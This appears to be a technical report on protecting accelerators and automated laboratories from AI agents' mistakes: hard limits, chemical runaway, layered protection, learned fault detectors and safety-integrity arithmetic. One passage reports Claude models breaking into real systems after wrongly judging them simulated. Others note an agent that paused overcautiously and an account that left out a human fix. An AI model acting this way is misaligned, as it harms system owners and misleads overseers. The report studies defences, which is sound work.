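
A software check can still be a hard limit if the agent cannot edit it. Coding agents routinely edit files, so the check must be deliberately kept separate from the files they can change. At Duke, the filter runs under its own user account, and the agent can reach it only through a restricted channel. But none of the software checks meets Schmidt's rule against relying on complex software for critical protection. They reduce the number of bad commands that reach the machine, and a simpler mechanism has to stop the rest.

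Osprey lets a facility require human approval for every use of a tool, skip approval, or let Claude decide when to ask. The last option is not a hard limit, because human review then depends on the judgement of the model it is supposed to check.

### What a gate can miss

A gate that checks one value at a time, like the range checks at TRIUMF, can approve a dangerous combination, such as two channels that together put too much power into one laser beam. The Duke filter checks such totals only if the operators think of them and write them into the configuration.

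Du and colleagues reduce the number of possible combinations by giving agents tools that each carry out several steps. To take an image, an agent calls one tool with the positions to scan, and the tool moves the motors, operates the shutter and collects the data in a fixed order. The agent cannot rearrange these steps, which also helps with limits on transitions. Two commands sent at the same time can still conflict, so the tools should mark an instrument as busy and reject further commands until it has finished.

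Actions that depend on later measurements are a problem for any check that runs a script in advance. Duke's simulator always returns a photon count of zero. If a script raises the laser power only when the detector sees light, the simulation never reaches that instruction. Simulating every possibility quickly becomes impractical, because each yes-or-no measurement can double the number of paths:

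number of paths = 2ⁿ for n measurements

Twenty measurements give more than a million paths, so the filter rejects scripts that it recognises as depending on measurements. Wang and colleagues make no guarantee about measurement-dependent scripts that it misses. Osprey's run-time check avoids this problem because it compares the actual value with the limit just before the write. But such a software check could hardly keep up with pulses timed in nanoseconds.

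An approval can also be out of date. To save time, the Duke filter stores scripts that have passed and skips simulation for identical copies. If operators lower a limit from 80 to 60 milliwatts, a stored script that uses 70 can still run until someone cancels its approval by hand. The filter could cancel every stored approval whenever a limit changes, but Wang and colleagues decided that repeating all the simulations would take too long during routine tuning. Du and colleagues also warn that an agent's memory of an approval must never replace the official record.

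Wrongly written limits are harder to find because every check appears to work. While preparing instructions for the agent, Penkov discovered that the labels of the argon and nitrogen valves were swapped in the coating machine's configuration file. The software emulator used the same file, so recipes that worked in the emulator would have opened the wrong valve on the real machine. Penkov corrected the labels before the agent ran any recipes in the chamber. A gate cannot detect an error in the machine description it uses to check commands, but a sensor that identifies the gas could.

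Emulators also create a risk that an agent may mistake the real machine for a simulated one. In Osprey, the same code can run on simulated or real equipment, depending on one line in a configuration file. In "An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents", Anthropic (September 2026) found that Claude models had broken into real computer systems during tests after wrongly discounting evidence that their surroundings were real. Limits on real equipment should therefore apply whether or not the agent believes the equipment is real.

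### When people approve too much

Participants in the January workshop agreed that agents should have read-only access by default and that people should approve consequential actions. Human approval works best when requests are rare and the approver understands the machine. The workshop report warns about complacency and about minimally trained visiting researchers using the equipment outside normal hours. At those times, the only person available to approve a command may not know enough to judge it.

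The number of commands also makes it difficult for a person to approve each one. Spending ten seconds on each of QuEra's 12,500 evaluations would have taken about 35 hours, and few people would still be reading carefully by the end. The Therac-25's operators similarly learned to press "P" after every pause. QuEra's staff instead set the safety limits in advance and let the agent work within them.

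Duke divides the work similarly. The filter handles routine scripts automatically, and operators review the few actions that could do irreversible harm. But a token from an operator can approve more than one use, and it remains valid in later sessions until it is used up or someone revokes it.

Approvers can also lose the knowledge they need to judge a proposed setting. The workshop report calls the loss of manual skill the most critical structural risk of automation, and recommends regular training and drills in running the equipment by hand. An operator who has not tuned a magnet for two years may approve a setting of 1.7 amperes without noticing that it is wrong.

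## Chemistry and materials laboratories, where stopping may not be safe

The LHC can dump its beam in less than half a millisecond, after which the beam can do no more harm. A trip is therefore nearly always the right response to a fault, and accelerator protection relies on this. But in a chemical reactor the energy is in the liquid itself, and an emergency stop may switch off the pump and stirrer that were keeping the reaction under control.

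### One reaction, with and without cooling

Exothermic reactions release heat. Suppose an automated laboratory runs one in a stirred vessel that holds a kilogram of liquid, and a pump sends coolant at 50 °C through a jacket around it. At 60 °C the reaction produces 40 watts. Like many reactions, it runs about twice as fast for every 10 °C of warming:

heat produced = 40 W × 2^((T − 60) ÷ 10)

The jacket removes heat in proportion to how much warmer the liquid is than the coolant:

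heat removed = 4 W per °C × (T − 50)

| Liquid temperature | Heat produced | Heat removed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 °C | 40 W | 40 W | Steady |
| 65 °C | 57 W | 60 W | Cools back towards 60 °C |
| 70 °C | 80 W | 80 W | Balanced, but the slightest warming tips it over |
| 80 °C | 160 W | 120 W | Heats up faster and faster |

Above 70 °C, the jacket can no longer keep up. Chemists call this a thermal runaway.

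Now suppose an emergency stop cuts the power to everything. The coolant stops flowing, and nearly all the heat stays in the liquid. If warming the liquid by one degree takes 2 kilojoules, the temperature rises by 1.2 °C in the first minute and faster after that. It reaches 70 °C after six minutes, 80 °C after nine and 90 °C after ten and a half. The reaction uses up reagent, which delays this slightly. If the power returns after ten minutes, restarting the pump will not save the experiment.

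The final temperature depends on how much reagent has yet to react:

temperature rise = heat still to come ÷ (mass × heat capacity)

If the robot added all the reagent at the start and the reaction has yet to release 300 kilojoules, the liquid would heat up by 150 °C, to 210 °C. Most common solvents boil well below that, so the vessel could burst unless the vapour has a way out. If a pump adds the reagent slowly instead, and only a tenth of that heat has yet to be released, the liquid would heat up by 15 °C, to a peak of 75 °C.

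Slow addition therefore works much like a beam dump, because the reaction soon runs out of reagent once the feed pump is switched off. But this only works if the reagent reacts as it arrives. If the liquid is too cold or badly mixed, unreacted reagent builds up while the pump's log looks normal.

Cooling also depends on stirring. If the stirrer stops and the jacket removes heat half as well, the jacket removes 20 watts at 60 °C while the reaction produces 40, and the two no longer balance at any temperature. Restarting the stirrer can make the overheating worse, because it mixes in all the accumulated reagent at once.

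### What has to keep running

A trip for this vessel has to switch some things off and leave others on.

| Function | Response to a trip | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reagent feed and heating | Stop | Both add energy |
| Cooling | Keep running | The reaction continues to produce heat |
| Stirring | Keep running, with no automatic restart if it has stopped | The jacket and any added quench need a well-mixed liquid |
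| Vent and fume extraction | Keep open and running | Gas and vapour need a safe way out |
| Quench | Keep ready, and add if cooling fails | It stops the reaction itself |

In chemistry, quenching means adding something that stops a reaction, and is unrelated to a magnet losing its superconductivity. If the quench depends on a powered pump, one electrical fault could disable the cooling, the stirring and this last resort together. The usual defences against such a common-cause failure are backup power and valves that move by spring or gravity to a safe position when power is lost, which should be closed for the feed valve and open for the coolant valve.

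The safe state also changes during the experiment. Before the first reagent goes in, switching everything off is fine. During the addition, a shutdown should stop the feed but keep the cooling running. Once all the reagent is in, there is no feed left to stop, and the cooling has to run until the reaction has finished. A laboratory therefore needs to define a safe state for each step, and the protection system must reliably detect which step the experiment has reached.

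The blog essay *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?* describes a DNA-copying set-up at the University of Washington in which an AI agent watches the reaction and asks the researcher whether to continue. If the researcher says no, the instrument moves to a safe state, a 4 °C hold, instead of switching off.

Waiting for an answer can also be dangerous. *Model Hardware Standard*, a summary of several agent trials by the software company noze, reports that QuEra's agent often paused before steps it judged even slightly risky, which left some experiments idle all night. QuEra preferred this to an agent with too little caution. That is sensible for a laser, but a half-finished exothermic reaction continues while the agent waits for approval.

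### The process industry's layers

Chemical plants handle this problem with several layers of protection, each of which should work if the ones before it fail. For the vessel in the example, they might be:

1. Basic control adjusts the coolant to keep the liquid at 60 °C.
2. An alarm at 63 °C calls an operator.
3. A safety instrumented system acts at 65 °C. It has its own thermometer, logic and valves, and it stops the feed and starts a backup coolant pump. This is the process industry's counterpart of a machine protection system.
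4. A relief valve, or a thin disc that bursts at a set pressure, lets vapour out before the vessel fails. It needs neither power nor software.
5. Containment, such as a catch tank and a blast screen, limits the harm from whatever escapes.

If the cooling fails, the alarm sounds after a little over two minutes, and the safety instrumented system acts after three and a half. The liquid passes the point of no return at six minutes. That leaves two and a half minutes for the safety system to take effect, so if the backup pump needs 30 seconds, Sakharov's timing ratio is a comfortable 0.2.

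The operator has less than four minutes from the alarm, which may be enough for someone in the room. Sisson (2026), in *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed*, describes remote supervision at A-Lab, the powder laboratory in Berkeley. When a rack jams or a sample spills at night, the robots halt, and a sleeping graduate student gets an email and a Slack message and can log in to look through the cameras. Halting suits a jammed rack, but with the vessel in the example, the student would have to wake up, log in, understand the problem and fix it in under four minutes.

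Some materials processes are too fast for any human response. *Safe-SDL* (2026), a safety proposal by researchers in China, gives the example of flash heating, which can exceed 3,000 kelvin within milliseconds. It recommends automatic protection that uses continuous optical measurements to respond in time. It also advises reducing the demands on that protection by limiting the total energy available and including enough thermal mass that the materials can withstand even a complete cooling failure. The best time to apply these limits is during experiment design, before an AI has any settings to explore.

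### Which layers a self-driving laboratory may lack

| Layer | Typical form in an automated laboratory | Possible gap |
|---|---|---|
| Basic control | Controllers in each instrument, with software that schedules them | No defined safe state when the schedule pauses |
| Alarm | A message to a researcher | Nobody is close enough to act |
| Safety instrumented system | Cut-outs built into individual devices | They protect the device, not the reaction |
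| Relief | Vented glassware | The vent may be too small for a new reaction |
| Containment | A fume cupboard or enclosure | Its designers may have assumed smaller quantities |

The third row is probably the easiest to overlook because a hotplate with an over-temperature switch appears to have independent protection. The switch prevents the plate from overheating, but it measures the temperature of the plate, not the liquid, and a runaway reaction in the liquid supplies its own heat after the plate is off.

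Robots have a similar problem. *PREVENT* (2025) notes that the laser scanners and force sensors on mobile robots don't detect spills, contaminated gloves or stray vials in their path, and that a robot may drop a vial without detecting it. Few methods let a robot determine whether it is safe to continue. Similarly, the coating machine that Penkov and colleagues studied could not detect missing glass.

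People may not fill these gaps either. *Chemist Eye* (2025), which proposes camera monitoring, lists overheating reactions among the most common causes of laboratory fires. It also notes that self-driving laboratories attract engineers and computer scientists who may have no training in chemical safety.

These individual examples don't show how common each gap is. Many automated laboratories work with such small amounts that the missing layers matter much less. A vessel a tenth as wide has a thousandth of the volume but a hundredth of the surface, so each gram cools about ten times as easily, and there is far less material to escape. The missing layers become dangerous when a laboratory moves to larger vessels or more reactive chemicals but keeps the same software.

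### What the safety proposals add

In *Steering towards safe self-driving laboratories* (2024), Leong and colleagues also argue that safety must become central to the field as these laboratories take on a wider range of chemistry. They compare the field's development with that of other autonomous technologies, such as cars. Their perspective article makes a case for safeguards but does not test one. The comparison with cars is useful for thinking about gradual increases in autonomy, but it needs care when applied to emergencies, because a self-driving car can usually slow down and pull over, while a reactor may have no similarly safe way to stop.

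*Safe-SDL* sets out a full design in which an AI writes the plan and a small trusted program, the safety kernel, decides whether the equipment may carry it out. Each operation has six phases. The software logs the request, locks the equipment and records its state, simulates the change, checks the simulated path against the limits, runs the operation under continuous monitoring, and confirms the result. Control barrier functions, the filters that Williams and colleagues tested at Los Alamos, correct commands while the operation runs.

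In the main illustration, an AI planner proposes adding a catalyst all at once. The simulation predicts a runaway reaction with a spike to 300 °C, so the safety kernel rejects the plan and prompts the AI to try again with slower addition. The AI then proposes adding the catalyst drop by drop over 30 minutes, and the kernel accepts. Slow addition is good chemistry because it keeps the amount of unreacted material low. But the kernel's check depends on the simulation having accurate values for how much heat the reaction releases and how fast. *Safe-SDL* acknowledges that novel reactions need conservative assumptions until someone has measured them, and many of these laboratories exist to find novel reactions.

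Like the Simplex design, *Safe-SDL* limits operation to states from which the controls can still recover, which is especially valuable for reactors. Suppose a glass vessel can withstand 90 °C. At 80 °C, the reaction produces 160 watts of heat and full cooling removes only 120, so no cooling command can keep the liquid from reaching 90 °C. The useful limit in this example is just below 70 °C, and an engineer can find it only by comparing heat production with cooling capacity.

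The weakest part of *Safe-SDL* is its plan for what happens after a failure. It borrows its six phases from databases, where a program can cancel a half-finished transaction and restore the old records, and it likewise prescribes an abort with "appropriate rollback". But a laboratory can't unmix two reagents, so an abort halfway through an addition has to bring the experiment to a new safe state, which somebody has to work out in advance for every step.

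The proposal presents existing systems and case studies as validation, but it runs no tests of its own.

| Part of *Safe-SDL* | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The premise that language models miss laboratory hazards | Other researchers' benchmarks, which test models on questions and scenarios |
| Layered software with approval steps | Osprey and UniLabOS, a laboratory operating system, have features of this kind |
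| Six-phase protocol | Proposed; UniLabOS has a simpler two-phase version that authorises an action, then carries it out and checks the result |
| Barrier functions for reactors | Proposed; the mathematics is established, but there is no reactor test |
| Simulation that prevents a runaway | One case that the paper calls documented, without measurements |
| Formally verified safety kernel | Proposed; it cites Safe-ROS, a robot architecture with a few verified components |

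The paper is version 1.0 and leaves deployment results to later versions. Its rule for granting more autonomy also requires too little evidence. A laboratory could move up a level after a number of operations without an incident, typically hundreds. But 300 operations without an incident are still compatible with a true incident rate of 1%. That rate might be acceptable for spilled water, but not for a reaction that could burst its vessel.

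### Two trials with real instruments

Genentech, a biotechnology company, and Carnegie Mellon University each used Anthropic's Model Hardware Standard to test a language-model agent on laboratory equipment in 2026. Both published accounts, which noze and *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?* summarise.

At Genentech, Claude ran a routine measurement of protein concentration with a liquid handler, a robotic arm and a plate reader. Its task was to find the pipetting speeds that best matched an expert's transfers. It settled on about 140 microlitres per second for water and 10 for a thicker protein solution, which Genentech's specialists considered reasonable. It also recovered by itself when the machine failed to pick up a pipette tip.

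Then bubbles formed in the protein solution and caused an error. Claude retried in the same well with different settings, which agitated the liquid and made more bubbles. Bubbles distort the volumes and the optical reading. Anthropic reports that researchers had to guide Claude to recognise that the problem was physical and not a software bug. After they told it to move to a clean well and mix less, it did so for the rest of the run, and the team saved the lesson as reusable instructions.

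Bubbles in a protein sample are harmless, but the same pattern of retries would be dangerous in a reactor. Retrying is often the right response to a software error because the failed attempt leaves nothing behind, whereas in a laboratory the first attempt has already changed the sample. A range check would not have helped, since every retry could stay within the permitted speeds. A rule allowing only one retry per well would have limited the damage and required no knowledge of bubbles. *Labference* (2026), a benchmark, now tests whether a robot's next action suits what actually happened.

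The Carnegie Mellon team tested the protection more directly by creating six faults: a missing plate, a rotated plate, a busy plate reader, a disconnected camera, an unreachable device and an active emergency stop. The system blocked all six before any device moved. The result is encouraging, and few other trials have tested refusals. But a system that misses more than a third of such faults could still block six out of six by chance. All six faults were present before the run began, when refusing to start is safe. The trial did not include a fault that appears after the reagents have mixed, when the system would have to choose which equipment to keep running.

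In the experiment, the agent measured how a signal changed with concentration, using a harmless dye in place of a drug. The highest concentrations saturated the reader and the curve fitted badly. The agent discarded the plate, lowered the top concentration from 200 to 100 micrograms per millilitre and repeated the run with no human input.

An expert would probably have done the same. *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?* nevertheless usefully distinguishes permission to operate an instrument from permission to change the experiment. Changing a dye experiment affects only materials and the quality of the results, but changing a reactive mixture also affects safety, because doubling the concentration roughly doubles the possible temperature rise. In the vessel described earlier, the possible rise would increase from 150 °C to 300 °C even if the pump, heater and stirrer all stayed within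 their limits. A laboratory that lets an agent change concentrations needs a hard limit on the total heat the mixture could release.

### Accidents and near misses

The public record of accidents in self-driving laboratories appears to be thin, and what exists is hard to use. *Safe-SDL* lists four kinds of incident in deployed systems: reactions that overheated under conditions an AI had recommended, robot collisions, mix-ups between materials, and lapses in biological containment. It gives no dates, places or counts, so readers can't tell how often each kind happened.

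The one case it describes in some detail harmed nobody. An automated synthesis made an unwanted by-product with exactly the same molecular mass as the intended compound. The laboratory's mass spectrometer could not tell them apart, so the system continued and produced a complicated mixture. Adding a second kind of measurement, which distinguishes molecules by structure, solved the problem. The same mistake could be hazardous if a later step were safe for the intended compound but not for the by-product.

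The lack of incident reports may be partly due to the small quantities involved, because most failures only spoil a sample. Weak reporting could explain it equally well. The Therac-25 overdoses showed that an absence of reports is poor evidence of safety, and a laboratory has even less reason to publish a near miss that ruined one plate. Accounts of successful experiments can also leave out the times people stepped in to fix a problem. *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?* reports that when bubbles appeared in a reagent at the company Tetsuwan Scientific, a person carried the plate to a centrifuge and back, and that Anthropic's account omitted this.

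*Safe-SDL* proposes an international reporting system like aviation's, with anonymous reports to protect unpublished research. It also suggests that laboratories record incidents per operating hour, the share of safe operations that the protection wrongly blocks, and the time from detecting a hazard to acting on it. Laboratories could start recording these figures without waiting for an international body. Penkov and colleagues' list of 16 defects shows that a single campaign can produce plenty to report, even when nobody gets hurt.

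## Machine-learning detectors as part of the protection system

An AI that runs an accelerator or a laboratory needs a simpler system to protect the equipment from its mistakes. Machine learning can also help protect the equipment by detecting signs of a coming fault before any reading crosses a fixed threshold. Researchers have tested this most thoroughly at the Spallation Neutron Source (SNS), a proton accelerator at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee.

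### One pulse ahead

The SNS fires protons at liquid mercury to release neutrons for materials research. It sends 60 pulses a second, each lasting a millisecond. The differential current monitor measures the beam current before and after the superconducting part of the accelerator and stops the beam if too little comes out.

By the time the two current readings differ, the missing protons have already hit something. In *Uncertainty aware anomaly detection to predict errant beam pulses* (2021), Blokland, Ramuhalli and colleagues looked for a warning in the pulse before the errant one. They reasoned that nearly all the equipment involved in acceleration affects the beam, so a component starting to fail may slightly change how the current varies during a pulse. That pulse can still arrive intact, in which case the two readings are equal and a threshold on their difference detects nothing.

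The input is the current at the upstream sensor, which the monitor records 100 million times a second. The model uses 10,000 of these readings, covering 100 microseconds near the start of the pulse. The monitor was already saving the pulse before each fault, so the team had thousands of labelled examples from March 2021.

Their model is a Siamese neural network, which compares two inputs. One copy of the network receives a known normal pulse, and an identical copy receives the new pulse. Each copy reduces its pulse to a short list of numbers, and a final stage turns the difference between the lists into a score. Training minimises this error:

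error = α × (1 − y) × score² + y × max(β − score, 0)²

Here y is 0 for two normal pulses and 1 if one of them came just before a fault. The team set α to 2 and β to 1. A score of 0.3 then gives an error of 2 × 0.3² = 0.18 for two normal pulses, and 0.7² = 0.49 for a pair that includes a pre-fault pulse. Training therefore pushes the score towards 0 for normal pairs and towards 1 for the others. Engineers still choose a threshold, but they apply it to this learned score. Raising the threshold reduces false trips but causes the detector to miss more faults.

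Pulses start 16.6 milliseconds apart. The pulse and the monitor's other work take up to 4 milliseconds, which leaves 12.6 milliseconds to evaluate the pulse and block the next one. The network needed about 2 milliseconds on a test computer.

Stopping a pulse already under way is much harder. The time available is usually less than a microsecond, according to *Ultra Low Latency Machine Learning for Scientific Edge Applications*, which presents a chip design for the SNS. At SuperKEKB, the Japanese collider, the existing system takes 20 to 30 microseconds to dump the beam after a sensor detects a problem. *Anomaly Detection in Bunch Oscillations for Early Warning of Sudden Beam Loss* (2026) therefore looks for earlier signs of beam loss in how bunches oscillate.

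### Detection on recorded pulses

On recorded data, Blokland and colleagues' model detected more than 60% of pre-fault pulses at a false-trip rate of 0.05%, but most errant pulses at the SNS do little harm. About 200 a day end early because an accelerating cavity near the source drops out, and the beam can return after four pulses. Only about five a day lose significant beam in the superconducting section, where the losses can degrade the cavities.

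The team trained the model on pulses that ended early without significant beam loss. It detected just over 45% of the more damaging kind, which it had not seen in training, at the same false-trip rate, and this figure is more relevant to protection. It is encouraging that the model could detect an unfamiliar fault at all, and a version that estimates its own uncertainty appropriately gave these pulses higher uncertainty.

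The false-trip rate of 0.05% is uncertain because it corresponds to only about six errors in the test set's roughly 12,000 comparisons between normal pulses.

Detection rates were lower in a harder test that used data from eight beam configurations. In *Robust Errant Beam Prognostics with Conditional Modeling for Particle Accelerators*, Rajput, Schram and colleagues (2023) gave the network the machine's settings as an extra input. It detected 33% of pre-fault pulses at a false-trip rate of 0.1%, the highest false-trip rate that operators would accept. Separate networks for each configuration averaged 24%, so pooling the data helped.

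### Has it stopped the beam?

By April 2023, the SNS had connected its models to live data. *Machine Learning for Improved SNS Accelerator Health and Reliability* (Schram, Rajput and colleagues, 2023) describes a server that ran the Siamese network and published its results to the control system, though this does not by itself mean that the system acted on them. A simpler model ran on a programmable chip and responded within 100 microseconds.

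*Towards Continual Machine Learning for Particle Accelerators* (Rajput, Schram and colleagues, 2025) reported that the SNS models had become significantly worse in deployment. Operators change the beam settings, and equipment ages in ways that no sensor measures. When the team retrained a model only on the latest of 14 configurations, it became less accurate on earlier ones. Mixing stored examples from those earlier configurations into the training kept its accuracy stable. However, the test measured how accurately the model reproduced normal pulses, and the team left fault prediction and operational deployment for later.

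Kasparian, Rajput and colleagues later added the beam's phase to the inputs (*Machine learning at the Spallation Neutron Source accelerator and target*, 2025). *Outlook for AI/ML tools for SNS* (Ruisard and Zhukov, July 2026) still described efforts to put machine learning into use as ongoing. None of these accounts reports that a prediction has stopped the beam in regular operation.

### How small false-trip rates add up

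At 60 pulses a second, the SNS would send 5,184,000 pulses in a full day:

false trips per day = 5,184,000 × false-trip rate

A rate of 1 in 100,000 therefore gives about 52 unnecessary stops a day. The model's reported rate of 0.05% gives 2,592, or one every 33 seconds. Over the same day, the model would detect about two of the five serious beam losses, so only about one stop in 1,150 would prevent a serious loss. Even if we also count the early-ending pulses it predicts, fewer than one stop in 20 would be justified.

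Blokland and colleagues give a precision of 0.999, but 99.9% of alarms would be real only if half of all pulses came just before a fault.

Whether so many false trips are acceptable depends on how long each one lasts:

| Time lost per stop | 52 false trips a day | 2,592 false trips a day |
|---|---|---|
| 4 pulses (automatic restart at the SNS) | 3.5 seconds | 2.9 minutes |
| 39 seconds (manual restart and return to full power at the SNS) | 34 minutes | 28 hours |
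| 2.4 hours (the LHC's fastest recovery in 2011) | 125 hours | 6,200 hours |

The model is feasible at the SNS only because the beam can restart automatically after four pulses. If restarts were manual, clearing one day's false trips would take more than a day.

Even with automatic restarts, the model's false trips lose more beam time than it saves by preventing ordinary faults. Each serious loss it prevents saves about 39 seconds, or roughly 88 seconds a day in total, while false trips lose 173 seconds a day. The case for using it depends on preventing rarer damage. In July 2021, one beam loss triggered a cavity problem that took about an hour to recover from and forced operators to run cavities at lower fields. Preventing one such outage every six weeks would make up for the lost time. Blokland and colleagues accept this trade-off but write that nobody will know the real benefit until the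 system is active.

Detectors for other faults may raise too many false alarms to be worth using. Schram and colleagues report that another model predicted 50% to 80% of failures in the accelerator's high-voltage supplies with less than 1% false positives. They concede that even this false positive rate may be too high for use in the field.

The false-trip rate is easy to measure while the detector cannot stop the beam. If about 300,000 normal pulses pass without a false trip, the rate is below 1 in 100,000 with 95% confidence, and the SNS sends that many pulses in 83 minutes. Measuring the detection rate takes much longer because it requires real faults. At five serious losses a day, collecting 100 takes 20 days, and the machine may drift in the meantime.

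### Cameras in the laboratory

*Chemist Eye*, the camera system for self-driving laboratories, has a similar problem with false alarms. It uses a vision-language model, which can answer questions about images, to check whether people are wearing lab coats or may have collapsed. It can then alert staff and move robots out of the way. The version published in April 2026 reports success rates of 88% for spotting hazards and 95% for deciding where to send the robots.

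An earlier version of *Chemist Eye* reported 97% for spotting hazards. The figure fell after researchers at the University of Liverpool added 900 images of up to three people, some partly hidden. On these images, the best model for detecting a collapse correctly classified 97% of people in a collapsed position but only 83% of those who were fine. It took 12 seconds per image, so if it continuously checked one person who was fine, it could raise about 51 false alarms an hour. In practice, the errors would probably come in clusters, since consecutive images look alike.

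The 88% figure combines missed hazards and false alarms, so it is not a detection rate. But a sole barrier that did miss 12% of hazards would let about one in eight through.

The 95% figure depends on a fixed rule that ordinary software applied first, removing unsafe positions from the list of places the robots could go. Without any list, the two models that ran locally succeeded in only two to six of every ten trials, and sometimes placed robots close to a fire. The fire detector also uses a fixed threshold, which the researchers set at 55 °C on an infrared camera.

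The models in these tests were small, and current ones would probably do better. They would still need far more evidence than ten trials per condition, particularly since the tests replayed recordings and used people pretending to have collapsed. The Liverpool team writes that the system is not ready for full-scale safety use and intends it to complement fire alarms and emergency shutoffs.

### Adding trips without cancelling any

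A learned detector can still be useful if it misses most faults, provided that it can add a trip but never cancel one:

beam allowed = fixed protection gives its permit AND detector gives its permit

If the detector misses a fault, the fixed protection can still respond as it would have without the detector. At the SNS, the current monitor would keep its own thresholds and its direct connection to the machine protection system, and the model would only send that system extra requests to stop the beam.

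It is tempting to use a learned model the other way round, to filter out false trips. Suppose the fixed protection misses one real fault in 1,000, and the model wrongly cancels one real trip in 100. The share of real faults that get through is then:

0.001 + 0.999 × 0.01 ≈ 0.011

That is eleven times as many as before, even though the model is right about 99% of real trips.

Engineers can also break the rule indirectly by raising a fixed threshold because they expect the detector to warn earlier. This cancels some trips without changing the logic. Restarts need similar care. After a serious beam loss at the SNS, an operator has to decide whether the beam can safely return. If the detector predicts the fault, Blokland and colleagues want the beam to restart automatically once the fault has cleared. This saves time but removes the operator's check. An independent counter could require a manual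 restart after repeated stops, although a false trip every 33 seconds would soon trigger this requirement too.

Added trips can also do harm. When a pulse ends early at the SNS, the fields in a cavity prepared for a longer pulse can briefly rise too high, which may cause further cavity problems. Unnecessary stops could have the same effect unless the cavity controls receive a signal in time. The false trip at CERN's SPS in 2004 damaged the machine directly, and stopping a chemical reactor's cooling pump could cause a runaway reaction. A learned detector should therefore be able to request only responses that are safe at that moment.

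Frequent false trips would also tempt people to mask the detector, as operators at the Tevatron did with their loss monitors. The detector therefore needs its own input and mask, so that switching it off leaves the fixed protection working. Engineers could also limit how many trips it can trigger in an hour; once it reached the limit, it could only raise alarms. Such a limit is acceptable if the fixed protection is adequate by itself. In that case, a crashed detector need not stop the beam either, but operators should know that it has crashed.

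### Functional-safety standards

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on equipment responding correctly to a hazard. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469, 2024) is the main international guidance on AI in this field. It covers AI inside a safety function, such as a learned fault detector; conventional safety functions that protect AI-controlled equipment, such as a fixed interlock around a tuning program; and AI used to design safety functions.

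TR 5469 is a technical report that offers guidance and lays the groundwork for later standards, according to the certification company Nemko. It does not prohibit machine learning in safety functions or set binding requirements for it. Carmakers also have a specification from ISO (2024) on AI in road vehicles.

ISO/IEC is developing TS 22440, a more demanding successor to TR 5469. ISO/IEC registered the first part, on requirements, in May 2024. The planned second part gives guidance. The third part, which gives examples of application, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026.

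Until the requirements are final, a laboratory that relies on a learned detector for safety has to develop much of the safety argument itself. It would need to show how often the detector misses real faults, how it performs after the machine drifts, and whether it shares sensors with the protection it is meant to back up. The SNS model would be hard to justify on the last point, because it gets its data from the same current monitor that stops the beam.

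## Calculating how much protection an exploring AI needs

One hazard can wreck a machine in a millisecond, while another on the same machine only wastes an afternoon. Engineers therefore have to work out the protection for each hazard separately, by asking six questions:

1. How fast does the damage develop? If people and software are too slow, only automatic hardware or a solid absorber will help.
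2. Is the damage reversible? An AI can learn from mistakes that people can undo or cheaply replace.
3. Can an independent sensor detect the danger, one that the AI neither relies on nor controls?
4. Can someone write the danger as a fixed limit? "Loss below 30 nanoamperes" is easy to write, but "no bubbles" is not.
5. How often will the AI approach it? Each occasion on which protection must act to prevent harm is a demand.
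6. How reliable is each layer of protection, and which parts do the layers share?

People who know the machine can usually answer the first four. Demand rates and reliability also take some arithmetic.

### Safety integrity levels

The process industry grades protection by safety integrity level (SIL), a target for how rarely a safety function may fail dangerously. A dangerous failure leaves the function unable to act when it has to. Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee (2025), in *Whitepaper on the topic of how to manage safety instrumented functions (SIFs)*, give the limits from the standard IEC 61511:

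| Level | Probability of failure per demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

The per-demand figures apply to functions that face at most one demand a year, and the hourly figures apply to functions that work continuously. When demands come more often than once a year, the standard allows either measure and doesn't explain how to choose. The choice matters for an exploring AI. In an example from Lundteigen and colleagues, increasing the demand rate from 2 to 20 a year raises the per-demand requirement from SIL 2 to SIL 3 but leaves the hourly requirement unchanged.

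The LHC's loss monitors have a target of about 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, the upper limit of SIL 3. Guaglio, Dehning and Santoni explain in *Reliability of Beam Loss Monitors System for the Large Hadron Collider* how CERN arrived at it. They assumed that a missed loss would destroy a magnet, which would cost 250,000 Swiss francs and cause about 30 days of downtime. No comparable machine existed, so they had to guess how often dangerous losses would occur. Experience with CERN's previous collider suggested more than 10 a year, they hoped for fewer than 1,000, and they settled on 100. They used a risk table to get SIL 3 from these estimates.

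They also tried working backwards from the 16 spare magnets that CERN planned to have for 20 years of operation. This allowed a failure rate 20 times higher, so the target is only a rough guide to what the machine needs. It is still demanding. Todd expected about 8,000 runs of ten hours each over the LHC's lifetime, and the chance of a dangerous failure in that time is:

80,000 hours × 10⁻⁷ per hour = 0.8%

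### Hidden faults and frequent demands

Many dangerous failures stay hidden. A relay with welded contacts looks normal until it has to open. Suppose such failures occur at a rate λ, a test every T hours finds and repairs them, and demands arrive at random at a rate D. If the relay fails s hours before the next test, the chance that at least one demand comes before the test is:

1 − e^(−Ds)

The failure is equally likely at any time between two tests, so s can have any value from 0 to T. Averaging over those values gives the share of failures that end in an accident, and multiplying by λ gives the accident rate:

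accident rate = λ × [1 − (1 − e^(−DT)) ÷ (DT)]

This assumes that failures are rare, that tests find every one, and that the first demand after a failure causes an accident, which reveals the fault.

When demands are much rarer than tests, the bracket is close to DT ÷ 2. The accident rate is then D × (λT ÷ 2), where λT ÷ 2 is the usual formula for the probability of failure on demand. When demands are much more frequent than tests, the bracket approaches 1 and the accident rate approaches λ. These limits match the two simple rules that Lundteigen and colleagues give. In *Demand rate and risk reduction for safety instrumented systems*, Hokstad (2014) likewise argues for using one general expression at both low and high demand rates.

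Suppose λ is 2.28 × 10⁻⁷ per hour and tests are yearly. At one demand a year, DT is 1 and the bracket is 0.368, so an accident happens about every 1,360 years. Real tests miss some failures. If they missed 10%, and those failures stayed hidden until a real demand, the interval would fall to about 1,160 years.

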